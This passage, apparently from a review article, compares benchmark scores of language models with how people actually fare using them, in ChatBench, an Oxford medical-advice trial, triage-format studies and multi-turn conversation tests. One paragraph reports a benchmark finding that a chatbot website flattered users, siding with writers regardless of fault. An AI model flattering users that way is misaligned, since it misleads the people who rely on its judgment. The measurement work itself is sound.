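| Llama, moral scenarios | 79 | 31 | 49 | 72 | 74 |

The letter-only scores differed from the user-with-model scores by 21 percentage points on average, while the free-text scores differed by only 10. Much of the letter-only error comes from the answer format, since a model that must reply with one letter can't write out its working. A tester who can't afford participants can therefore about halve the error by letting the model answer in free text.

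The remaining error depended on the model. GPT-4o's free-text score was too high in every subject except moral scenarios. Llama's was within five points of the direct-to-AI result in mathematics and physics, but 23 points too low in moral scenarios. People got 79% of the moral scenarios right by themselves, and working with a model that scored 49% did not significantly lower their results.

GPT-4o's free-text scores were 25 points higher than Llama's on average. When people used the models, the lead shrank to 9 points in the direct-to-AI order and 5 in the answer-first order. People with GPT-4o still did at least as well as people with Llama in every subject, so ChatBench does not repeat the reversals that Lee and colleagues saw. The benchmark ranked the two models correctly but greatly exaggerated how much the choice mattered to these users. Chang and colleagues point out that a company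 might reasonably prefer a small model that runs on the user's own device if it performs only slightly worse.

Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, found a similar narrowing in a different task. They asked 112 people nine questions about a flight manual of more than 400 pages and gave them an assistant that could search it. Larger Llama models did better when the assistant answered alone. When people used the assistant, the researchers could not distinguish the 8-billion-parameter model from the 70-billion-parameter one, although a modest difference could easily go undetected with only about 37 people per group. The 3-billion-parameter model remained clearly worse.

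ChatBench's average scores also hide large errors on individual questions. The correlation between a question's free-text score and its user-with-model score was 0.45 in the direct-to-AI order and 0.46 in the answer-first order. Some of the mismatch is noise, because only a limited number of people answered each question. But Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would still have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if people using the model had been exactly as accurate as the model on every question. Adding people's unaided scores to the prediction raised the correlation only to 0.63 and 0.55 respectively.

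### How users lose and gain points

Chang and colleagues counted a conversation as mirroring the benchmark if the participant began with a near-exact version of the question, the model answered it, and the participant submitted that answer. Only 34% of conversations met this definition, based on labels generated by GPT-4o.

Participants often lost points by asking a slightly different question. One of the study's questions describes a bag with 4 red and 6 blue marbles. Someone draws a marble, does not put it back, and draws another. What is the probability that both are the same colour? The right answer is

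(4/10 × 3/9) + (6/10 × 5/9) = 7/15, or about 0.47

Suppose a participant forgets to mention that the first marble stays out of the bag. The chatbot might assume that it goes back in and calculate

(4/10 × 4/10) + (6/10 × 6/10) = 13/25, or 0.52

That isn't one of the four options, but 8/15 (about 0.53) is. The participant could easily choose it, even though the chatbot correctly answered the question it received.

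The researchers counted the conversations in which a participant got a question wrong even though the model they were using had answered it correctly in all 50 free-text attempts. There were over 300 with GPT-4o and 116 with Llama.

| What the model told the participant | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer | 36% | 23% |
| A wrong answer | 21% | 43% |
| No clear answer | 43% | 34% |

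In most of these conversations, the participant's first message did not closely match the question. But in about a third of the GPT-4o cases, better wording would not have prevented the error, because the model gave the right answer and the participant chose something else.

Participants also sometimes correctly answered questions that a model, working alone, got right in fewer than 10% of its free-text attempts. In nearly half of those cases, the model had given them the correct answer during the conversation, so a person's wording can improve a model's answers as well as worsen them. In the rest, participants reached the correct answer without getting it from the model. They overruled wrong answers more often with Llama, which made more mistakes, and this helps explain why the gap between the models narrowed.

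In the answer-first order, people using the chatbot corrected 54% of their wrong answers and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. Someone who would get 55 of 100 questions right alone would gain about 24 and lose about 6, for a total of roughly 74. A little of this improvement might come from having a second try.

But people don't reliably catch errors. Froma and colleagues asked participants how long it takes to turn a plane around at the standard rate. The assistant often gave the time for a full circle instead of a half turn, and many participants copied that answer, even when it was labeled as the time for a 360-degree turn.

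### People with a chatbot against the chatbot alone

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reanalysed the ChatBench data with a statistical model that separates the difficulty of each question from the skill of each person. They estimate that Llama raised people's accuracy by 16 points and GPT-4o by 24. They also conclude that people with GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, which seems to contradict the table above.

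The disagreement comes from the choice of model-alone score. Riedl and Weidmann put GPT-4o's score alone at 71% and Llama's at 39%, which are ChatBench's averages over all 396 questions when the models may answer only with a letter. When the models can write out their reasoning in free text, the averages are about 87% and 64%. People with GPT-4o averaged about 78%, which is better than GPT-4o's letter-only score but worse than its free-text score. People with Llama scored 69% to 73%, better than Llama alone under either method.

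The same choice weakens their finding that people improved even on questions "the AI could not solve alone". A model that fails a mathematics problem when it must reply with one letter may solve it in an ordinary conversation, and the participant may then just accept its answer.

Their comparison of individual people depends less on this choice. People who did well alone were only somewhat more likely to do well with a chatbot. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34, or 0.64 in a group that had answered more questions alone. People whose messages took account of what the chatbot did and didn't know also tended to do better with it, but not when they worked alone. Language models rated the messages for this quality, and the study can't show that it caused the better results. If working with a chatbot is partly a separate skill, a user-with-model score depends on the users as well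 as the model.

### A simulated user trained on the conversations

Chang and colleagues built a cheaper substitute for participants by having GPT-4o play the user. It received the exam question, wrote an opening message to the chatbot, and after each reply either wrote another message or chose an answer. They trained it on the real conversations about 237 of the questions and tested it on the other 159. The table shows how strongly each method's accuracy on a question correlated with real participants' accuracy.

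| Method | Participants using GPT-4o | Participants using Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, letter only | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Model alone, free text | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user from earlier research | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| ChatBench's simulated user, untrained | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| ChatBench's simulated user, trained | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Without training, the simulated user succeeded far too often because it didn't make the mistakes people make. Training brought its results much closer to theirs. For GPT-4o, the trained simulated user also predicted people's results clearly better than the free-text score did. For Llama, it raised the correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65 and cut the average error from 20 points to 17, a small gain from thousands of conversations. Both untrained simulated users predicted people's results with Llama less accurately than using no simulated user.

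The training conversations came from people using the same two models that the researchers then tested, so the results don't show whether the simulated user would work for a new model, which is when a tester would most want to avoid recruiting people. *SimulatorArena* (2025) used simulated users based on profiles of real ones, and reports a correlation of over 0.7 with people's ratings in maths tutoring and document writing, at 3% of the cost of human evaluation. That figure doesn't show how well the simulated users match people in reaching a correct answer.

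### Paid participants and assigned questions

ChatBench's participants had no personal reason to care about the marbles. The bonus was meant to make them try harder, but in a pilot it raised accuracy by only about 3 points. Participants may have ignored some correct answers because they were hurried or bored, and someone with a real problem might read more carefully. But participants also had the complete question and four options in front of them, so a careful reader could see that an answer of 0.52 matched none of the options and suspect that something was missing. People asking their own questions have no list of options to check against.

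The ban on copying and pasting probably lowered the share of conversations that mirrored the benchmark. In Froma and colleagues' study, which had no such ban, pasting the question was the most common strategy. Chang and colleagues defend the ban by arguing that a real question is usually in someone's head, with no text to paste. This is plausible for a worried patient but less so for a student with a worksheet. The free-text score is a better guide for the student, because it shows what happens when someone pastes the whole question and accepts the answer.

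Participants could also have secretly used another chatbot. The researchers found little sign of this in their pilots, where 63 of the 66 answers that people corrected after using the study's chatbot matched what it had told them.

The age of the models is a bigger limitation. Leading models now get nearly all MMLU questions right, which leaves users few errors to catch. Users can still leave out facts or reject a correct answer, so people might now fall further short of the model's score. Newer models may also be better at noticing a missing fact and asking for it, which would narrow the gap. ChatBench's 10-point error is good evidence that the two kinds of score can differ substantially, but it is not an estimate of the difference today.

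### The chatbot product and the model behind it

ChatBench's participants used a chat window that the researchers had built. In a finished product such as ChatGPT, the company adds instructions and chooses settings that outsiders can't see. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* measured how much the product itself changes a score, without human participants.

Between March and May 2026, its researchers sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, through both the API and the companies' websites. They repeated each question five times. To keep the comparison fair, they submitted each question to the API and the website within seconds of each other, opened a new chat for every question, and turned off memory and, where possible, web search.

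All seven systems scored lower on their websites than through the API, by 3.4 percentage points on average. They were also less consistent on the websites, where two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 94.8% of the time, compared with 96.9% through the API. GPT 5.4 Thinking's average loss was about as large as the difference between its API score and GPT 5.3 Instant's.

Some gaps were much larger than the average. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 94% through the API and 75% on the website. Another benchmark uses posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong, and versions rewritten to reverse who was at fault. A model loses a point if it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 73% through the API but only 44% on the website, so a tester who used the API would have badly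 underestimated how often the product flatters its users. There were exceptions, such as GPT 5.3 Instant, which did slightly better on the website in a test of social bias.

Rankings also differed between the API and the website, with an average correlation of 0.52 and only 0.11 on MMLU. The MMLU figure exaggerates the disagreement because all seven systems scored between about 92% and 96%, so tiny differences could reorder them. On a knowledge test where scores ranged from 12% to 63%, the correlation was 0.96.

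Using the systems through their websites lowered their MMLU scores by only about 1.6 points, far less than GPT-4o's scores fell when ChatBench's participants used it to answer mathematics and physics questions. The comparison is rough because the models and questions differ, but it suggests that on exam questions the user affects the score more than the product does.

The researchers tried to reproduce the websites' behaviour through the API. They added publicly circulated copies of the companies' hidden instructions, which made the answers about as inconsistent as those on the websites but barely changed the accuracy gap. Changing the settings for randomness and reasoning effort didn't explain the gap either. The researchers could not confirm that each website ran the same version of the model as the API, so some of the gap may come from a difference between models, though people who use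 the websites get the less accurate answers either way.

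## Members of the public seeking medical advice from a chatbot

ChatBench participants could see the whole question and its four possible answers, but someone with a worrying symptom has to decide what to tell the chatbot and then what to do about its reply. Researchers at the University of Oxford tested how well people do both by giving them a written description of an illness and recording what care they would seek.

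### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific between August and October 2024 and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, one running OpenAI's GPT-4o, one Meta's Llama 3 and one Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Participants worked through up to two scenarios each, and the researchers collected 600 responses per group.

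Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which covered common conditions ranging from a cold and hay fever to gallstones, a blood clot in the lung and bleeding around the brain. In one, the participant played a 20-year-old student who had suddenly developed a severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios also included irrelevant details about the person's life and medical history, so participants had to work out which facts mattered. The doctors revised each scenario until all three agreed on the best of five actions: self-care, a routine appointment with a GP, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance.

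Participants chose one of these actions and listed the medical conditions that had influenced their choice. To score the lists, the researchers asked four other doctors which conditions they would consider in each scenario and combined their answers. A participant's list counted as correct if at least one condition on it matched one the doctors had named. The researchers also gave the full scenarios and the same questions directly to the three models.

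### Where the right answers were lost

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one during a conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

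On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while participants who used them did so in about a third. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot groups, which puts its success rate at no more than about 48%. All four groups were about equally good at choosing an action. They were right 43% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and they tended to choose care that was not urgent enough.

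Some participants never gave the model all the information it needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario, and found that in 16 the first message left out necessary facts. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

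Amelung, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *How sensitive do we want AI to be?*, re-examined 12 of the trial's conversations using a rating scale from medical school admissions, and found that the models rarely asked the targeted questions a doctor would have asked. In one conversation, a user with months of abdominal pain asked twice whether they needed to be seen that day, and both times the chatbot replied that it could find no information. In another, the chatbot sent an empty message. The researchers picked the longest conversations from two scenarios, so these probably have more problems than most, but they show that users were not responsible for every failure.

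Information was also lost after the model replied. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations or more, but participants left it out of their final answers in roughly half of those cases or more. Choosing was hard because the models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had chosen at random from the models' suggestions.

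In one conversation that Amelung and colleagues reproduce, a user played an exhausted new mother who had almost fainted. The chatbot listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar as possible causes. When the user asked whether the situation was urgent, the chatbot replied that this would require a full understanding of her symptoms and history, and advised her to seek help if she was worried. Someone with no medical training would struggle to decide what to do from these answers.

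In the trial's best-known example, two participants given the scenario about bleeding around the brain told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised the first to lie down in a dark room and the second, correctly, to seek emergency care. Only the second had written that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of such a bleed. Bean and colleagues present the example as inconsistent answers to very similar messages, but the sudden onset was a medical reason to answer them differently. The advice to the first participant was still dangerous, and a doctor would want to know how the pain began before recommending rest.

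Participants' opinions of the chatbots did not reflect these results. Participants who used GPT-4o did no better than the control group at choosing an action and did worse at naming conditions, yet they were more likely to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Exam questions and simulated users as predictors

Bean and colleagues also checked whether automated tests would have predicted how participants did. They took 236 questions about the scenarios' conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models usually scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark. Their exam scores were higher than users' scores for choosing an action in 26 of 30 comparisons, and higher than users' scores for identifying conditions in all 30. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of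 its users answered the matching scenario correctly.

MedQA scores were too high, and they also largely failed to show which cases users would find difficult. This may be partly noise, since there were only six questions about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain. With only three models, the comparison also can't show whether exam scores identify the best model for patients.

Next, the researchers replaced the participants with simulated users. They instructed GPT-4o to play the patient, use everyday language and rely on the other model's help because it had no medical knowledge. In 300 conversations, ten for each combination of model and scenario, the simulated users chose the right action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. They did much better than people, especially at naming conditions, and their results varied far less. In 26 of the 30 combinations,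 either all ten simulated users chose the right action or none did.

To see whether the simulated users at least struggled with the same scenarios as people did, the researchers fitted a straight line for each model:

people's score = a + b × simulated users' score

If b is 1, people score 10 points higher on a scenario where simulated users score 10 points higher. If b is 0, simulated scores don't help predict which scenarios people find hard.

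| Model | b for the right action | b for a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | −0.01 ± 0.34 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | −0.17 ± 0.29 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

The values of b for actions make the simulation look somewhat worse than it was. Suppose that simulated users score either 0 or 100% on every scenario, while people's scores range from 20% to 70%. Then b can't be higher than 0.5, even if the simulation correctly separates the easy scenarios from the hard ones. This doesn't explain the poor results for conditions, where b was close to zero or negative for all three models, although the margins of error are wide with ten scenarios per model. The researchers had not trained their simulated user on real conversations, though such training had helped considerably in ChatBench.

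### What the fall from 95% to a third includes

The fall looks like a measure of how much people lose by talking to a model, but some of it may come from the scoring rule. A list counted as correct if any condition on it matched, so longer lists had an advantage. If each condition on a list of k has an independent probability p of being right, then

P(at least one is right) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 0.34, the share of suggestions in the conversations that were correct, a list of one condition includes a correct one 34% of the time, a list of two 56% and a list of five 87%. Real suggestions are not independent, but the example shows that a model could score far higher than a participant just by listing more conditions. Participants listed 1.33 conditions on average, and the article does not report the average for the models alone. If the models typically listed four or five, their longer lists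 would explain a large part of the gap.

The choice of action doesn't have this problem, because participants and models each had to pick one of five actions. The gap is also much smaller. The models alone were right only 56.3% of the time, so even a participant who gave the model every detail and always followed its advice would often have chosen wrongly. GPT-4o's users scored at least 20 points below GPT-4o alone. For Llama 3, the difference was not statistically significant.

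The comparison with the control group is stronger evidence than the comparison with the models alone, because both groups of people answered the same questions in the same way. It shows that these chatbots didn't help people choose the right care and made them worse at naming a relevant condition. The second result matters less for safety, since a patient doesn't need to know the name of an illness to go to the emergency department.

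Some public accounts of the trial went further than this. In a summary on an Oxford website, Bean and colleagues wrote that people are "better off using online searches" or their own judgment, which is true of naming conditions but not of choosing an action. The accounts also give two different explanations of what went wrong, and the trial's conversations support both. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) blames the models' "inaccurate and inconsistent information". In Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, Adam Mahdi, one of the trial's senior researchers, put more weight on communication, saying that AI has the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from it.

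It is harder to tell how the results would change with real patients. The participants were paid £2.25 to act out an illness. Someone in real pain can describe it from experience, but may be frightened and has no written list of symptoms to work from. Bean and colleagues used written cases to avoid putting anyone at risk and to give every group the same problems. Few other studies observe what people do after a chatbot gives them medical advice. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of the research, found that evidence on whether people follow such advice was based largely on what they said they intended to do.

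### Medical students who entered the whole case

A smaller trial of GPT-4o had a very different result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), 68 medical students at Marburg University in Germany diagnosed three written cases of inflammatory disease. All of them could use websites and books, and half could also use ChatGPT. The students with ChatGPT gave the correct main diagnosis in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without it. The students with ChatGPT also did slightly better than the model alone, whose top suggestion was right 71.6% of the time.

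The procedure prevented much of the loss seen in Oxford. Students started with a standard prompt that asked for five possible diagnoses, each with a likelihood and a short explanation. If they left out part of the case, staff had them enter it again. The students also knew enough medicine to judge the suggestions. Roemer and colleagues think the prompt and the complete information probably contributed to the good results, but the two trials differ in too many ways to show how much each factor mattered. The ChatGPT group also had an advantage unrelated to the model, because they had already attempted each case once without it.

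Medical training doesn't guarantee that people will use a model well. Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model by itself.

In Marburg, the benefit depended heavily on the case. For a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of students with ChatGPT found the diagnosis and none of the control group did. For a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, ChatGPT did harm. Before using it, 73.5% of the group had the right diagnosis. The model usually suggested the juvenile form of the disease instead, and afterwards only 52.9% were right. Two students asked about the age limit for the juvenile form and kept their original answer. (The figures printed for the third case, lupus, are identical to the overall results and are probably a copying error. The averages imply about 94%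 with ChatGPT and 41% without it.)

The trial used only three cases at one university, so it is weak evidence about how much a model helps in general. But GPT-4o helped these participants, who knew the subject and gave it the full case, far more than it helped those in the Oxford study, so the Oxford result does not hold for every use of the model.

### Triage scores that depend on the form of the answer

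Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care, as the Oxford participants did when they chose an action. When a model works alone, its triage score, such as the 56.3% in the Oxford study, can depend on how testers ask the question. This was disputed in 2026, after Ramaswamy and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, had under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, recommending less urgent care than the reference label indicated. The researchers had told it to choose one of four letters, rely only on the information in the message and ask no questions.

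In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much such results depend on the format. In their first study, published in March, they gave five models 17 scenarios, some of them similar to the original ones. The models were right 63.6% of the time with the exam-style instructions and 70.1% when they received a message written like a patient's and could answer freely. In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 attempts when it had to choose a lettered answer, but in all 25 when it could write a reply. GPT-5.2 went from four out of 25 to all 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

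The result reversed when the researchers tried a more careful version. They took the 60 basic cases that Ramaswamy and colleagues had released and rewrote them in a patient's words without adding or removing facts. A doctor checked the rewritten cases. The researchers then tested six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right level of care | Emergencies under-triaged |
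|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the exam-style instructions | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

This time, the models did worst when the case was described in a patient's words and they answered in free text, the combination closest to ordinary use. The emergency figures come from only four cases, two of asthma and two of a dangerous complication of diabetes, so one difficult case can change them a lot.

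The 50% also depends on how the judges scored the replies. For one diabetes case, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones immediately, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. Two model judges, instructed to assign one of the four letters based on a reply's main recommendation, often scored such replies as "within 24–48 hours". They scored no free-text reply to an emergency as less urgent than that. A doctor who reviewed two of these replies considered them safe and appropriate.

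Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may also give different advice when it has to answer by choosing a letter, and that their design can't separate this from the effect of scoring. They withdrew their earlier suggestion that natural conversation fixes triage errors. In their original title, they had blamed the format and "not model capability", which they changed to "not only model capability".

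Their study had no participants, so it can't confirm or refute the Oxford results, but it points to a difficulty users might face. In 60% of the free-text replies, how urgently the patient should seek care depended on something the patient still had to check or report. A doctor might regard this as good advice, but someone at home has to carry out the checks, interpret them and turn the plan into a single decision, as the judges did, or else reply and let the model revise its advice.

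### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford trial with current models. These models can diagnose illness very well when the information is available. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, solved up to 85% of a set of difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, more than four times the rate of a group of experienced physicians.

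MAI-DxO had to ask questions and order tests to get information, which is harder than answering an exam question. But its information came from a case record, whereas a real person may misunderstand a question, forget a symptom or ignore the conclusion. The study provides strong evidence of diagnostic ability but little evidence about whether a worried person would get the same benefit.

Models may also improve less at triage than at diagnosis. In one condition of *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), GPT-4o chose the right level of urgency for 42.0% of 112 messages, GPT-5 for 45.5% and GPT-5.4 for 42.9%. All three recognised every emergency, so their errors were in the less urgent cases. These results come from one narrow field, but in them the newer models did little better than GPT-4o, the model used in Oxford.

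*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) examines how recent models respond to an incomplete first message. The researchers use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague complaint and a description that a clinician could act on. Most benchmarks start after someone has closed this gap. The researchers wrote four conversations that began with a harmless-sounding message and revealed a danger later. One patient was vomiting and suspected food poisoning, then later mentioned a "sugar problem" and a skipped injection.

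In July 2026, the researchers tested OpenAI's chat-latest, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all four. In 9 of the 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Eight of the 12 first replies did include at least three questions relevant to urgency, but a patient who reads the advice about fluids and bland food may stop before reaching the questions. When the researchers added a short instruction to ask first, none of the 12 first replies gave self-care advice.

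Models that asked questions before giving advice didn't always ask the right ones. In the scripted conversations, the patient eventually revealed the important facts whatever the model did, so the researchers also ran two of the cases with a simulated user that disclosed medical facts only in answer to questions. In the vomiting case, diabetes came up before the patient mentioned skipping insulin in one of three conversations without the instruction to ask first, and in none of three with it. In the swollen calf case, the models uncovered a recent long car journey, a risk factor for blood clots, in all six conversations. Once the decisive facts were known, every model recognised the danger and recommended more urgent care.

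Hua and colleagues describe their work as a demonstration. They ran each conversation once, scored the results themselves and had no human participants. Still, their results fit the Oxford finding that models can have the relevant knowledge but fail to obtain a fact they need to apply it, and suggest that some recent models still have this weakness.

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, is the largest test with people's own symptoms. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app discussed their symptoms with a chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one of five versions, all built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user guide the conversation, much as an ordinary chatbot does. The researchers instructed the other four to gather more information by asking either the standard questions that doctors learn or questions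 the model chose.

The researchers counted a result as accurate if the model's list of up to five possible diagnoses included the participant's diagnosis from a health professional. The four interviewing versions were about 28% more accurate on average than the user-guided one. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. This is much better evidence for interviewing than Hua and colleagues' four written cases, because the participants were describing real symptoms and the researchers assigned the versions at random.

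It also has weaknesses. Only 1,228 of the participants reported a diagnosis, and some of them may have misremembered it or been misdiagnosed. Breda and colleagues also found that the model's lists were more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations, but the doctors couldn't ask their own questions.

The Fitbit study is hard to compare with the Oxford study, mainly because its accuracy figures don't show how many users went on to seek the right care. A list of five diagnoses can contain the right one without helping the user to recognise it, which is where many of the Oxford participants went wrong.

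## Instructions given over several turns instead of all at once

The scripted patients in Hua and colleagues' test mentioned the decisive facts only after the model had replied. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of such delays on a much larger scale, using a simulated user who revealed instructions from existing benchmarks bit by bit.

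### Splitting an instruction into pieces

One of their examples is a problem from GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark. Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long does he need to get 60? Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. The researchers split the problem into pieces, which they call shards, along these lines:

1. How long until Jay is ready?
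2. He is going to fight his sister.
3. He makes 20 an hour.
4. He wants 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

The first piece always gives the goal, and the others can come in any order. If a model answers after the fourth piece, its answer will probably be 3 hours, which is reasonable until the fifth piece arrives.

GPT-4o proposed the splits and the researchers checked them. GPT-4o-mini then played the user. After each reply from the model being tested, it chose the piece that best fitted the conversation and rephrased it, revealing at most one piece per turn. If the model asked how fast Jay works, for example, the simulated user could answer with the third piece. A program scored every answer the model gave, and the conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out. Nobody told the model that the information would arrive gradually. When the researchers read a sample of the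 conversations, they found that simulation errors had affected the result in about 2%.

The study covered six tasks with about 600 instructions in total. It tested 15 models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-3.1-8B, and ran each instruction ten times per model and setting. The table gives the average of the models' published scores, out of 100.

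| Task | Whole instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 72 | 66 | 51 |
| Database queries | 88 | 81 | 36 |
| Commands to other software | 90 | 89 | 51 |
| Maths word problems | 87 | 86 | 60 |
| Captions for tables | 36 | 36 | 24 |
| Summaries with citations | 22 | 21 | 14 |

The paper's introduction describes the result as a fall from 90% to 65%. That is close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's result in maths, but the average over all models and tasks fell from about 66 to 40. The often-quoted figure of 39% is the average relative loss. Individual models lost between 34% and 50%, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did not have smaller losses than the others.

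The middle column is the control, which uses the same reworded pieces but gives them all at once. Models kept 95% of their original score on average, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The score was high partly because the researchers had discarded any instruction on which the combined pieces scored below 80% of the original in a preliminary test. But that selection makes the control useful, since models can follow the remaining instructions in either wording.

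Spreading a task over several turns does not in itself lower performance. In a seventh task, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a German document equally well whether they received it two sentences at a time or all at once. A new sentence doesn't change the earlier translations, whereas the detail that the snowballs melt changes the whole answer.

### Aptitude and unreliability

A model's replies vary by chance, so Laban and colleagues also measured how much the ten scores for an instruction differed:

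aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Suppose a model writes captions for the same table ten times in each setting and gets these scores:

| Setting | Ten scores, in order | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 80, 80, 85, 85, 90, 90, 90, 90, 95, 95 | 88 | 95 | 95 − 80 = 15 |
| One piece per turn | 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 70, 80, 90, 90 | 59 | 90 | 90 − 20 = 70 |

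Laban and colleagues found that splitting instructions over several turns lowered models' aptitude by 16% on average and raised their unreliability by 112%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, aptitude fell from 83 to 71, while unreliability rose from 13 to 50. A model's good runs are almost as good as when it gets the instructions all at once, but its bad runs are far worse. Laban and colleagues conclude that models mostly become less reliable rather than less able.

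The two measures exaggerate this contrast, however, because four of the six tasks score each run as either 0 or 100.

| Correct runs out of ten | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that drops from ten correct runs to two keeps a perfect aptitude score and has the same unreliability score as one that drops to eight. These measures do show that a model can often still solve the task on a lucky run, but the average is a better guide to how much someone with only one conversation stands to lose.

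### Early guesses and long replies

Models often answered before they had enough information. In the Python and maths tasks, the average score was 31 when the model first answered in the first fifth of the turns, and 64 when it first answered in the last fifth. Some of this gap may be because instructions that lead a model to answer early are also harder in other ways.

Models that had given a wrong answer tended to build on it instead of starting again. The last answers in split conversations were 20% to 300% longer than answers to instructions given all at once. Even the correct Python programs were 27% longer. In one maths conversation, Llama-3.1-8B first described four pastries unrelated to the problem, and eventually gave the calories for only one of the products it should have added up.

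Longer replies were also associated with lower scores in five of the six tasks. In Python, the runs with the shortest replies scored 55 and those with the longest scored 43. Laban and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same instruction, so harder instructions can't explain this. They suspect that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later treats as if the user had stated them. But a conversation stops at the first correct answer, before the later and longer replies, so early success may also explain why some runs had shorter replies.

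In the summaries, models also neglected the middle of the conversation. After eight turns, 20% of citations were to documents from the last turn and only 8% to documents from the second or third.

### Reminders, lower randomness and fresh starts

The researchers tried two kinds of reminder on the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers.

| Setting | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Whole instruction | 86.8 | 93.0 |
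| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One piece per turn, then a final message with every piece | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The final reminder worked better, but a chatbot can't tell which of a user's messages will be the last. The reminder's partial success is good evidence that the earlier conversation hurts performance. GPT-4o failed in 40.9% of the split conversations. Assuming the reminder didn't cause any new failures, it fixed about 43% of these. Giving GPT-4o the same pieces in a fresh conversation would have fixed at least 78%, because its failure rate there was only 9.1%.

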